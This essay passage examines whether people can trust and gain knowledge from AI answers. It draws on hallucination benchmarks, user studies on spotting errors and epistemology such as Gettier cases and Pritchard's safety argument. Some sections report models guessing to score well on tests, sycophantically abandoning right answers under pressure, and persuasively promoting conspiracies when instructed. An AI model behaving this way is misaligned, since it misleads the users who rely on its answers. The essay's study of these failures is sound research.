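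The argument about scoring identifies an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing that incentive causes. Three of the four people who made the argument worked at OpenAI, which trains models and chooses what to reward, so blaming only the tests would be too generous to the company. A developer that wanted a more cautious model could train one and accept lower test scores.

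### A test that counts the guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the knowledge test used in that ranking. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the researchers' employer, released a 3,000-question revision in October 2026, having removed questions that had become too easy. The test is deliberately hard. When it first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong.

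The test gives each model two main figures. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

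It would be easy to read the first of these figures as meaning that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are false. But the rate leaves out every question that the model gets right. A user who believes whatever the model answers needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong. If *a* is the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, that share is

(1 − *a*)*h* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*],

leaving partial answers aside. With an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 59% would make about 28% of the given answers wrong, and a rate of 4% would make about 2.6% of them wrong.

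Real accuracies differ between models. Artificial Analysis puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 58% and Gemini 4 Argon at 48%. Some other accuracies can be worked out from its net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, so its accuracy must be about 65%. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so it should be between 65% and 79%.

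| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 79% | about 57% | about 13% |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | between 65% and 79% | 59% | between 14% and 24% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | about 65% | 50% | about 21% |
| **Gemini 4 Carbon** | 58% | 11% | about 7% |
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 48% | 4% | about 4% |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have similar hallucination rates, but a smaller share of Fable's answers are wrong because it answers more of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate can also make a weak model look more reliable than it is. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%. If such a model answered only a hypothetical 5% of the questions correctly, 60% of the answers it gave would still be wrong.

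Gemini 4 Argon is the most reliable of the five. About 96% of its answers are right, compared with 87% of Fable's. But it answers fewer questions. On 1,000 questions, a user would get 480 true answers and about 20 false ones from Argon, and 790 true answers and 120 false ones from Fable. In a 1986 book, Goldman treated the capacity to produce many true beliefs as a merit separate from reliability, and called it power. Argon is better than Fable for a user if a false answer does more than about three times as much harm as a true answer does good. Ben would probably prefer Argon too, since a translator that gave him no answer would at least have sent him to look for another one.

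These error rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the test's questions are more like the 500 rare ones in the earlier example than the 9,500 common ones. The test is also meant to measure recall, so a chatbot that looks things up may do better. Models have also improved quickly. The best net score rose from barely above 0 in November 2025 to 67 a year later, even though the questions had become harder.

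The figures vary even for a single model. In September 2026, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50%, which would mean 13% of Argon's answers were wrong. A month later, on the revised version, that share was 4%. Over the same period, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate only fell from 51% to 50%. The rate can also change with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high reasoning effort, which makes it do more computation before answering, but 4% at medium effort. Naming the model therefore doesn't fully describe what a user did, because two people could ask Carbon the same question at different settings, and one would be relying on a more cautious process than the other.

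A common worry about such tests is that models saw the questions during training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average gap between net scores on the two sets was only 0.2 points, so exposure to the published questions does not seem to have distorted the results much.

Much of the guessing seems to depend on how developers train and configure their models. When Gemini 4 Argon cannot give a right answer, it gives a wrong one far less often than Claude Opus 5.5 does. In *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Oxford ethicist Carissa Véliz says that an AI gets things wrong because "it doesn't understand the world because it doesn't inhabit it". That may partly explain why models make mistakes at all, but it doesn't explain the difference between these two, since neither inhabits the world. The more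 cautious models in the table are also less accurate, so caution may reduce accuracy, although five models are too few to show that one causes the other.

### News and everyday claims

Some people ask chatbots whether a picture they have seen online is real. In an analysis published in August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, on subjects that included wars, AI-generated images and quarrels in the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation in reply.

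Full Fact chose claims that it knew to be false, so its analysis can't give an error rate for news questions in general. It is still relevant to ordinary users, who are especially likely to ask a chatbot about claims they already doubt. For such claims, a false answer may also be easier to find online than a true one. The models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims, so publishing a correction was not enough to prevent this. A chatbot with web access still has to find the correction and use it instead of the rumour.

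A 2025 BBC study, described by Stokel-Walker, found significant errors in more than half of chatbots' answers about the news. About a fifth of the answers introduced factual mistakes, such as wrong dates, numbers or names. Chatbots also altered or made up about one in eight of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles. Models have improved since, so these rates may well have fallen. The BBC has an interest in how chatbots treat its journalism, but that is no reason to think it miscounted the quotations.

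The gap between "more than half" and "a fifth" shows how much an error rate depends on what counts as an error. A tester who counts only wrong facts will report a much lower rate than one who also counts other serious faults. The narrower count is the right one for someone who wants to know when an event took place, but understanding a dispute may require the wider one.

Reliability also depends on what counts as one answer. A reply to a news question may contain twenty claims. If each has a 98% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is about 67% (0.98²⁰). A reader who believes the whole reply therefore has about a one in three chance of believing something false, compared with 2% for a reader who takes a single date from it.

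## Can people tell when an AI answer is wrong?

A model's mistakes do less harm if its users catch them, and whether they can depends on what information they have. Someone who knows when Leonardo da Vinci lived but still believes a chatbot that dates the Mona Lisa to 1815 has *missed* an error she could have noticed. Ben's error was undetectable because nothing he could read or remember showed that "after" was wrong.

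When people in an experiment believe a false answer, either of these may have happened. Closer attention would help someone who misses errors, but not Ben, who needs new information such as a second translation. Users could not spot some errors unaided but could find them with a quick search. These count as missed if the user was free to search.

### Errors that readers could have noticed

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it a question from a list and got false information back. One reply made a claim that should look doubtful to almost anyone, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant wrote in a more conversational style. Liao and Sundar think this style stops people from seeing the assistant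 as a machine that lacks intuition and judgment.

People can doubt the claim about ginger without medical training, so this experiment comes close to measuring whether people miss errors. But it measured how credible people found the information, and someone can rate a claim as a little more credible without believing it.

Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to check the reply. One group had to click a verification button before going on, another could choose to click it, a third saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth saw nothing. According to the university news report *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower it. People who chose to click may already have had doubts, but that can't explain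 a drop in trust among those who had to click.

Everyone in this experiment received false information, so anything that lowered trust looked like an improvement. But most answers from a good chatbot are true, and a reader has to pick out the false ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a reader who rejects half of all the answers regardless of content will accept 450 right answers and 50 wrong ones. She loses half of the true answers, and 90% of what she accepts is true, the same as if she had believed everything. A reader who rejects 70% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones will accept 810 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so 96% of what she accepts is true.

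In *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong had fifteen people aged 22 to 27 judge ChatGPT's answers with and without web search results. The participants recognised about 70% of the wrong answers as wrong. Search results did not consistently make them more accurate, but did make them view the answers more favourably. Because they knew their task was to judge answers, they probably looked harder for mistakes than people who just want to know something.

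The evidence on tone is mixed. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed with more of a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warmer, which fits Liao and Sundar's result. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that politeness made people less susceptible to hallucinations. The findings may not conflict, since a program can be polite without being warm or chatty, but they cast doubt on the idea that a pleasant manner always hides errors.

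### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A person who can't tell whether an answer is wrong can still decline to believe it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model nearly always got wrong, and in four of the experiments they showed answers it had produced earlier.

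In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In some later experiments, the researchers also offered a bonus of ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one. Declining neither earned nor lost money. The table shows the results of one experiment with 843 participants, in which the bonus groups saw a reminder of the rule at every question. The last column is what remains after the other two.

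| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no bonus** | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| **AI available, no bonus** | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| **No AI, bonus** | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| **AI available, bonus** | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under the bonus rule, someone with these average results would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. The bonus made people more careful, but not nearly enough to undo the effect of having the AI. In another experiment, 853 people saw the AI's answer automatically, as people now do on many search engines. Without a bonus, 7% of answers were right when the AI's answer appeared and 27% when it did not.

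Across the groups without a bonus, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Without a bonus, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With a bonus, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

People could have avoided some of these errors. In the table, people without AI or a bonus were right 17 percentage points more often than people with AI, so the AI's answer seems to have replaced a right one on at least that share of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. But some of those answers were probably guesses, because the marking was generous. The researchers accepted green, brown or blue for the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and "a car" for the vehicle a character drives. Someone who knew nothing about either film could be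 marked right for guessing "green" and "a car", but would be marked wrong for copying the AI's "Fiat 500".

Participants probably could not have detected the error from memory on most of the other questions. Those who had forgotten the film, or never seen it, had nothing to compare the AI's answer with. They might have searched the web, but the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

Marcoccia and colleagues say that people's readiness to answer can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. That is true of objective justification, but the participants presumably didn't know that the researchers had picked questions this model would fail. When the researchers put the same questions to three leading models, all of them failed on the vehicle but were often right about the rest. Someone used to models like those could reasonably have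 expected good answers and felt little need to say "I don't know". The experiment shows what happens when people, like Chloe, meet an unusually bad source that looks ordinary. It doesn't show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, or whether declining would then be wise.

### Confidence in the wrong places

To know which answers to doubt, a reader needs *discrimination*, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Knowing how often the model is wrong is not enough. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, when the model is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but has not identified any errors.

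In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three are old models now. The researchers also measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants could not see these probabilities.

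People overestimated how often the models were right, and the models' own confidence was a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Part of the overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and a participant who knew how well they do on ordinary questions could easily have expected more. That would not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because knowing a model's average accuracy doesn't help anyone pick out its errors.

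In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Magnus had argued that a chatbot's style is a poor guide to its accuracy, but people in this experiment seem to have used length as a guide.

Most participants were not experts in the academic subjects, so they could not detect many of the errors. But the models' confidence gave some indication of which answers were wrong. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to that confidence, with uncertain wording for low-confidence answers, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some errors had therefore been undetectable only because the explanations did not convey the model's uncertainty.

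Such warnings are limited by how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies that measured this. Given one right answer and one wrong answer picked at random, the model is typically more confident in the right one 70% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. Even a user with full access to the model's confidence would therefore still accept many wrong answers or reject many right ones.

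Talking a claim through with a chatbot may not expose its weaknesses. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative than the one that argued against it.

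The models in these experiments had permission to lie, so the results are weak evidence about honest mistakes. Truth had some advantages. Large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy than when it argued for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguing for one. A model told to use only accurate information was also much worse at promoting conspiracies, which suggests that this instruction protected people more than their own ability to recognize a bad argument did.

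### Citations that few people open

A citation gives readers something to check, so it could help them notice an error they would otherwise miss. It can also reassure people who never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any topic, and to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant web pages as citations, while others got random ones taken from questions that other people had asked.

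People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The researchers searched for the relevant pages after the chatbot had replied, so even a citation that looked apt did not show where the answer came from.

People could easily check a citation by moving the mouse over it to see the web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. The average ratings were 7.55 and 7.73, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

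People who checked also tended to trust the answers less. Ding and colleagues interpret this using the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, which suggests that trusting people involves not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised. On this view, people check because they already have doubts. Checking may also cause doubt, since finding an irrelevant web address is a good reason to trust an answer less.

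These participants missed bad citations, but the chatbot's answer could be true even if a random link beside it was irrelevant. The experiment did not establish which answers were true, so it can't show how often a citation led someone to believe a false answer.

Ten per cent is far below the share of people who used Liao and Sundar's verification button, but it is a share of answers rather than of people. Of the people who saw citations in Ding and colleagues' study, 42% checked at least one. A clearly marked button beside a health claim also prompts checking more strongly than a small citation number at the end of a sentence. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, even with fact-checking tools at hand. People who consulted other AI sources tended to be more accurate, though this may be because more careful people are more likely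 to consult them.

### When the expert is wrong

Experts can use their own knowledge to spot some errors that laypeople could never detect. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, and two of the weaker systems used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. A specialist would notice this at once, but most other people, including many physicists, would not.

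The strongest system, built on GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have got several problems wrong. When the researchers checked these problems with the experts who had supplied them, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected the errors, the AI's answers proved right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Each system attempted the full set only once under each set of conditions, so another run might give a slightly different score.

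An expert who compares an AI's answer with her own can therefore mistake a correct answer for an error. This becomes more likely as the AI improves. Suppose a set of 1,000 expert solutions contains 40 mistakes. A model that answers those 40 questions correctly but gets 300 others wrong disagrees with the experts 340 times, and the experts are wrong in about 12% of those cases. If a better model gets only 20 others wrong, there are 60 disagreements, and the experts are wrong in two-thirds of them. Expert disagreement is therefore much weaker evidence against the better model, even though the experts are just as accurate as before.

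*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed answers that six standard tests had marked wrong. On the three tests that drew their questions from public sources, 148 of the 152 cases they examined were errors in the test or its marking, and four were mistakes by the model. Many of these errors came from automatic marking rather than human judgment. In one case, a program gave no credit for a tension of *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

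Both studies looked for mistakes mainly where a model's answer differed from the official solution. A mistake that the expert and the model both make is therefore likely to go unnoticed. The corrections give models credit for right answers that had been marked wrong, but they tend to miss wrong answers that had been marked right, so a model's corrected score could still be a little too high.

Such disputes are also unusually easy to settle when they concern physics problems with definite answers, because an expert can recheck the calculation and find the faulty step. A historian who disagrees with a chatbot about why a government fell may have no comparable way to tell which of them is wrong.

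### Can hearers be required to monitor?

Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and Henderson, require hearers to watch for defeaters. The experiments suggest that users can easily overlook them.

If watching only requires being alert, many of the people in these experiments may qualify. Ding and colleagues' participants trusted relevant citations more than random ones, so some of them were paying attention. But people also responded to length and a conversational manner, which did not make the answers any truer. Even constant monitoring can help a hearer little if she is monitoring features like these.

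A stricter requirement is that hearers would notice a sign of error if there were one. Anyone who believed the claim about ginger would fail this test for that claim. A reader might also fail it for a true answer, if she would have accepted a false answer on the same point just as readily. Her belief would then be unjustified even though it was true and came from a reliable chatbot. Non-reductionists wanted to avoid demanding too much of ordinary hearers, but under this requirement, a large share of them may lack justification.

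They could reply that the experiments exaggerate the problem. Researchers include many false answers, choose topics that few people know well, and usually give participants little to lose. When Marcoccia and colleagues offered a bonus, people consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, so they could do somewhat better when they had a reason to. The requirement could also be limited to signs that a competent hearer would notice. The claim about ginger contains such a sign, but a wrong detail from an obscure film does not. This restriction is sensible, but it is harder to apply if even people who know the subject would often miss the sign. Whether people are at fault for missing it is a separate question.

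Undetectable errors create the opposite difficulty. Ben could meet even the strict requirement, because he might have noticed any sign of error in his translation. There was no sign, so his care didn't protect him. Chloe could be just as careful with a translator that makes far more mistakes of the same kind. Monitoring can therefore show that a hearer isn't gullible, but when errors are undetectable, only the reliability of the source makes her beliefs likely to be true.

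Users can also monitor an answer with outside tools, such as a verification button or a second model, which can reveal errors that even the most careful reading would miss. A theory could require users to take such steps when they are easy, but checking the answer or looking for evidence about it is more than staying alert while reading. Justification would also depend on the product. Two equally attentive people could read the same false answer, and only the one who had a verification button and didn't use it would have failed to meet the requirement.

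## If the answer you trusted is true, do you know it?

Ana and Dan both correctly believe that their forms are due after 1 March. They read the same sentence and had the same grounds for believing it. But Ana's translator gets nearly all such letters right, while Dan's gets perhaps 40 in 100 wrong. It seems natural to say that Ana knows when her form is due and that Dan only happens to be right.

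The traditional analysis, which *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) summarises, equates knowledge with justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have such a belief but still seem not to know. In one example, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the person who gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it is true only by coincidence. Philosophers call such examples *Gettier cases* and this kind of coincidence *epistemic luck*.

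Dan's belief looks like a Gettier case, as would the belief of a traveller who reads the right time from a station clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Dan's case strictly qualifies only if he is justified. An internalist who thinks his evidence was good will say that he has a justified true belief without knowledge. A reliabilist may deny that he was justified, which would explain more simply why he doesn't know. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Ernest Sosa's terms "accurate" and "apt" to language models. A performance is accurate if it succeeds, and apt if it succeeds through competence. If Dan's translator more or less guessed, its translation was accurate but not apt.

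### Is every true AI answer lucky?

Hunter Kallay and Kristina Gehrman, two philosophers writing in VentureBeat, claim that language models produce Gettier cases whenever their output is true. They compare users to travellers in an example by the eighth-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara. The travellers are looking for water and see a mirage, and when they reach the spot, they find real water under a rock. The model's statement is like the mirage, and the water is like the evidence for it, which probably exists somewhere in the training data. Kallay and Gehrman argue that this evidence played no role in the output, so the user is merely lucky that it exists.

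The comparison doesn't fit Ana. The travellers would have seen the same mirage even if the ground under the rock had been dry. But if the pension office had written "before" in its letter, Ana's translator would almost certainly have written "before" too. The letter's wording makes her belief true, and it also produced the sentence she believed.

The claim is more plausible for facts that a model recalls, because the evidence is further away. Suppose a model states that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. Historians settled on that date because of the evidence, other writers copied it, and the model gives it because so much of its training text does. Someone who learned the date at school and has forgotten everything else about the battle depends on a similar chain, and most people would say that she knows it. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls this kind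 of inherited connection "derivative answerability", which exists when people's corrections to their records survive in what a model learns from them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that models can reliably pass on information that people have justified, even though the models lack reflective justification of their own.

Kallay and Gehrman also say that language models do not reason, a claim that is hard to defend for current models. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24% of a set of hard logic puzzles with its reasoning switched off and 98% with reasoning at the maximum, so the intermediate steps must contribute to the answers. Kallay and Gehrman are more convincing when they warn about explanations that a model gives on request, since these may not describe how it reached its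 answer.

### Pritchard's argument

If people can learn from a source that doesn't itself know, as Stella's pupils seem to, nothing so far prevents Ana from knowing her deadline. Pritchard argues that she doesn't know it, at least if she simply trusts her translator. He grants that generative AI is reliable, so pointing to the translator's good record doesn't refute his argument.

Pritchard begins with two kinds of trust. A customer trusts a tax adviser, and a skydiver trusts a parachute. Both involve reliance, but trusting a person involves more. A client can rely on a slapdash adviser without trusting him if the adviser's boss audits his work. To deserve personal trust, an informant must at least believe what she tells people. Pritchard thinks even Stella fails this test. Her pupils can rely on her lessons about evolution, but they would feel betrayed if they found out she didn't believe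 what she taught. He holds that generative AI does not understand its own output and so cannot believe it. On this view, it is no more a candidate for personal trust than a thermometer is.

Generative AI might still deserve the trust that people place in objects. Pritchard says that deserving this trust requires *safety*, meaning that the outcome people are relying on could not easily fail to occur. He distinguishes safety from reliability, which he understands as a high probability of success. A parachute might open 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It would be reliable in his sense, but no sensible skydiver would trust it.

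Beliefs can be unsafe in the same way. Suppose someone believes that her national lottery ticket has lost, purely because the odds against winning are so long. Her belief is almost certainly true, but Pritchard says she doesn't know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, even though a misprint may be more likely than a win. He asks anyone still unconvinced to imagine an acquaintance tearing up their ticket because of the odds alone. They would be appalled, and would say the acquaintance didn't know the ticket had lost.

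Pritchard then argues that AI answers are unsafe. Models invent facts and sources, and when a user points out a false statement, they usually withdraw it at once. He infers that they show what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", a basic lack of concern for truth, rather than confusion or an intent to deceive. A model usually gives true answers because it has learned to imitate experts, but since it is indifferent to truth, it will easily give false ones too. Its answers are therefore reliable but fragile, and trusting it does not give users knowledge. People can still gain knowledge by using AI if they have independent support for what it tells them, for instance from checking it.

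### Does hallucination show indifference?

A model can produce falsehoods without being indifferent to truth. Kalai and colleagues attributed much of models' guessing to tests that reward it. A student who guesses on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers may still care a great deal about being right.

Some experiments suggest that models are closer to being confused. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studied wrong answers that a model contradicted when asked separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, yet give her correct birthplace when asked where she was born. When the researchers let three small models continue writing after such an answer, the models took it back at most about a quarter of the time. Signals inside the models predicted when they would. By altering these signals, the researchers could make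 a model take back its answers more than 70% of the time, or almost never. They conclude that a model takes back an answer only when it "believes" at that moment that the answer is wrong.

If that is right, these models were wrongly treating their answers as true, which Pritchard says does not happen. But it is uncertain what such signals measure. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) followed a similar signal in conversations with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The signal rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seemed to track persistence rather than truth.

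Pritchard's evidence from retraction is also incomplete. A model that withdrew its false answers when challenged but kept its true ones would not be indifferent to the truth. Retractions support his diagnosis of indifference only if models give up true answers about as readily as false ones.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) challenged models on arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, mostly without showing any new calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and after a mild challenge it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 65 percentage points. The test conditions may explain part of the difference, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that whether a challenge leads to self-correction depends on how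 much a model is allowed to write before answering again.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) found a similar spread when they challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with replies such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned right answers, while others strongly resisted the challenge. The models' initial accuracy did not fully explain the difference.

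In tests by Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, scripted users insisted three times on a wrong answer about a simple fact. Eight models with reasoning switched off ended up accepting it in only 1.3% of conversations. On hard puzzles, the models accepted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle themselves, but in 3.5% when they could. This looks more like an unsure person deferring to a confident one than like indifference.

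Models can also refuse to give up a false answer. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* describes a test of the model without an internet connection. The model, whose training data ended in 2024, accused the researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery when he told it the year, and accepted the date only after it gained access to live information. Pritchard says that models concede when challenged, whereas a deceiver would double down, but this model doubled down, apparently because it was mistaken. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) reports that some newer models resisted challenges that earlier versions had given in to, though later challenges still shifted their positions. One therefore cannot assume that current models in general will readily retract an answer.

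Pritchard could drop the claim about indifference and still argue that AI answers are fragile. A thermometer has no concern for the truth, yet a good one is safe, so indifference alone wouldn't make a source unsafe. He has more direct evidence from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can make a model describe a picture wrongly. But researchers usually have to search for such changes, and two pictures can be very similar even if one couldn't easily have turned up in place of the other.

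### Is the model unsafe, or only some of its answers?

A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. So safety, like reliability, depends on how we describe the method used to form the belief. If Ana's method was "asking this model anything", it covers many nearby questions that the model gets wrong. If it was "asking this model to translate a deadline in an ordinary official letter", it may cover almost none. Similarly, people who misread distant road signs can still know what a headline in front of them says.

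Because models hallucinate, Pritchard infers that their outputs are unsafe in general. Evidence on how models respond when challenged suggests that this is too broad. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared how much the type of question and the choice of model helped to explain when models gave in to pressure. Leaving the type of question out of their statistical analysis reduced its explanatory power three and a half times as much as leaving out the choice of model. They measured yielding to pressure, not hallucination, but the result shows how poorly a single verdict on a model can describe its individual answers.

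Suppose Dan's translator gets 40% of letters wrong because it can't read handwriting, but his letter was typed. Then his translation could not easily have been wrong, so he may know his deadline even though the translator is unreliable overall. Ana might not know hers if her letter were of a rare kind that her good translator handles badly.

Neither of them can tell which kind of letter they have, but Pritchard doesn't require people to be able to tell that their source is safe. The lottery player, for example, relies on the newspaper without ever having inspected the newsroom.

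### Why would a newspaper be safe and an AI with search not?

Pritchard counts the newspaper as safe because respected papers take considerable trouble to print correct results. The reader does none of this work, so trust alone can lead to knowledge if the source checks its information well enough. The same should hold for an AI system that looks up the winning numbers on the lottery's own website, because its answer would normally have been different if the numbers had been different.

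But search doesn't guarantee this. Reynolds says a system has "corrective control" only if current and sufficiently independent sources of information let it detect and repair new errors. Search gives a chatbot access to current information, but the chatbot may open last week's results or misread the right page, and nothing may catch the mistake before the user sees it. At a newspaper, an editor can check the page against the official numbers. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) similarly argues that passing a model's statement through a tool supports the statement only if the tool adds an observation the model didn't already have.

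Tran tested how much retrieved text helps small models on questions they got wrong even when asked again. A sentence that contained the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of these errors, leaving about a quarter to a third uncorrected. A sentence that lacked the answer repaired at most 12% under the main scoring method. Current leading models are much stronger and should do better. Whether an AI with search is as safe as a newspaper depends on how well it finds and uses its sources, and one that does this well could be safer than a careless newspaper.

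### What would a hundred runs show?

Suppose a tester gives Ana's letter to her translator 100 times, starting a new conversation each time. Models usually select their words partly at random, and the tester leaves this randomness on. Without it, the model would tend to produce the same translation each time, and 100 runs would reveal little more than one.

If the translator writes "after" 97 times out of 100 and "before" the other three, Ana's translation could easily have been wrong. With the same letter, model and request, only the random choice of words would have had to differ, much as a few lottery balls might have fallen differently. Anyone who accepts Pritchard's verdict on the lottery ticket, where the chance of error may be one in many millions, should say that Ana doesn't know her deadline. On a more lenient view, a belief is safe if it is true in nearly all nearby cases, so 97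 out of 100 could be enough. But the belief about the ticket would then be safe too, so defenders of this view need another explanation of why the ticket holder doesn't know.

If the translator writes "after" all 100 times, Ana is in a better position, but the error rate may not be zero. Huang and Zhang note that after 21 matching answers, the rate of the other answer could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence. The formula for this upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) for *n* runs, gives about 3% for 100 runs. Pritchard's flawed parachute, which fails once in 100 jumps on average, would have about a 37% chance of opening 100 times in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰).

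Repeating the question also tests only whether the model might have answered it differently. Suppose Dan's translator writes "after" in front of every date in an official letter. Dan's letter does say "after", so the translator will get it right 100 times out of 100, just as the stopped clock is right for everyone who looks at it in the same minute. But the office could easily have written "before", and Dan would then have believed something false. A tester could discover the fault only by changing the letter and checking whether the translation changed too.

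Reruns can also make the user's method safer. If the three slips in 100 were random and independent, a user who ran the letter three times and took the majority answer would go wrong only about once in 380 attempts. But this would not help Ben if his translator made the same mistake every time.

This also helps show what would count as Pritchard's independent support. Ana's years of good experience are evidence that her translator is reliable, which Pritchard already grants, but they don't make this sentence any less fragile. A second translator from another developer could make it less fragile, if a disagreement between the two would have led Ana to stop and look for help.

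### How widely does an answer hold?

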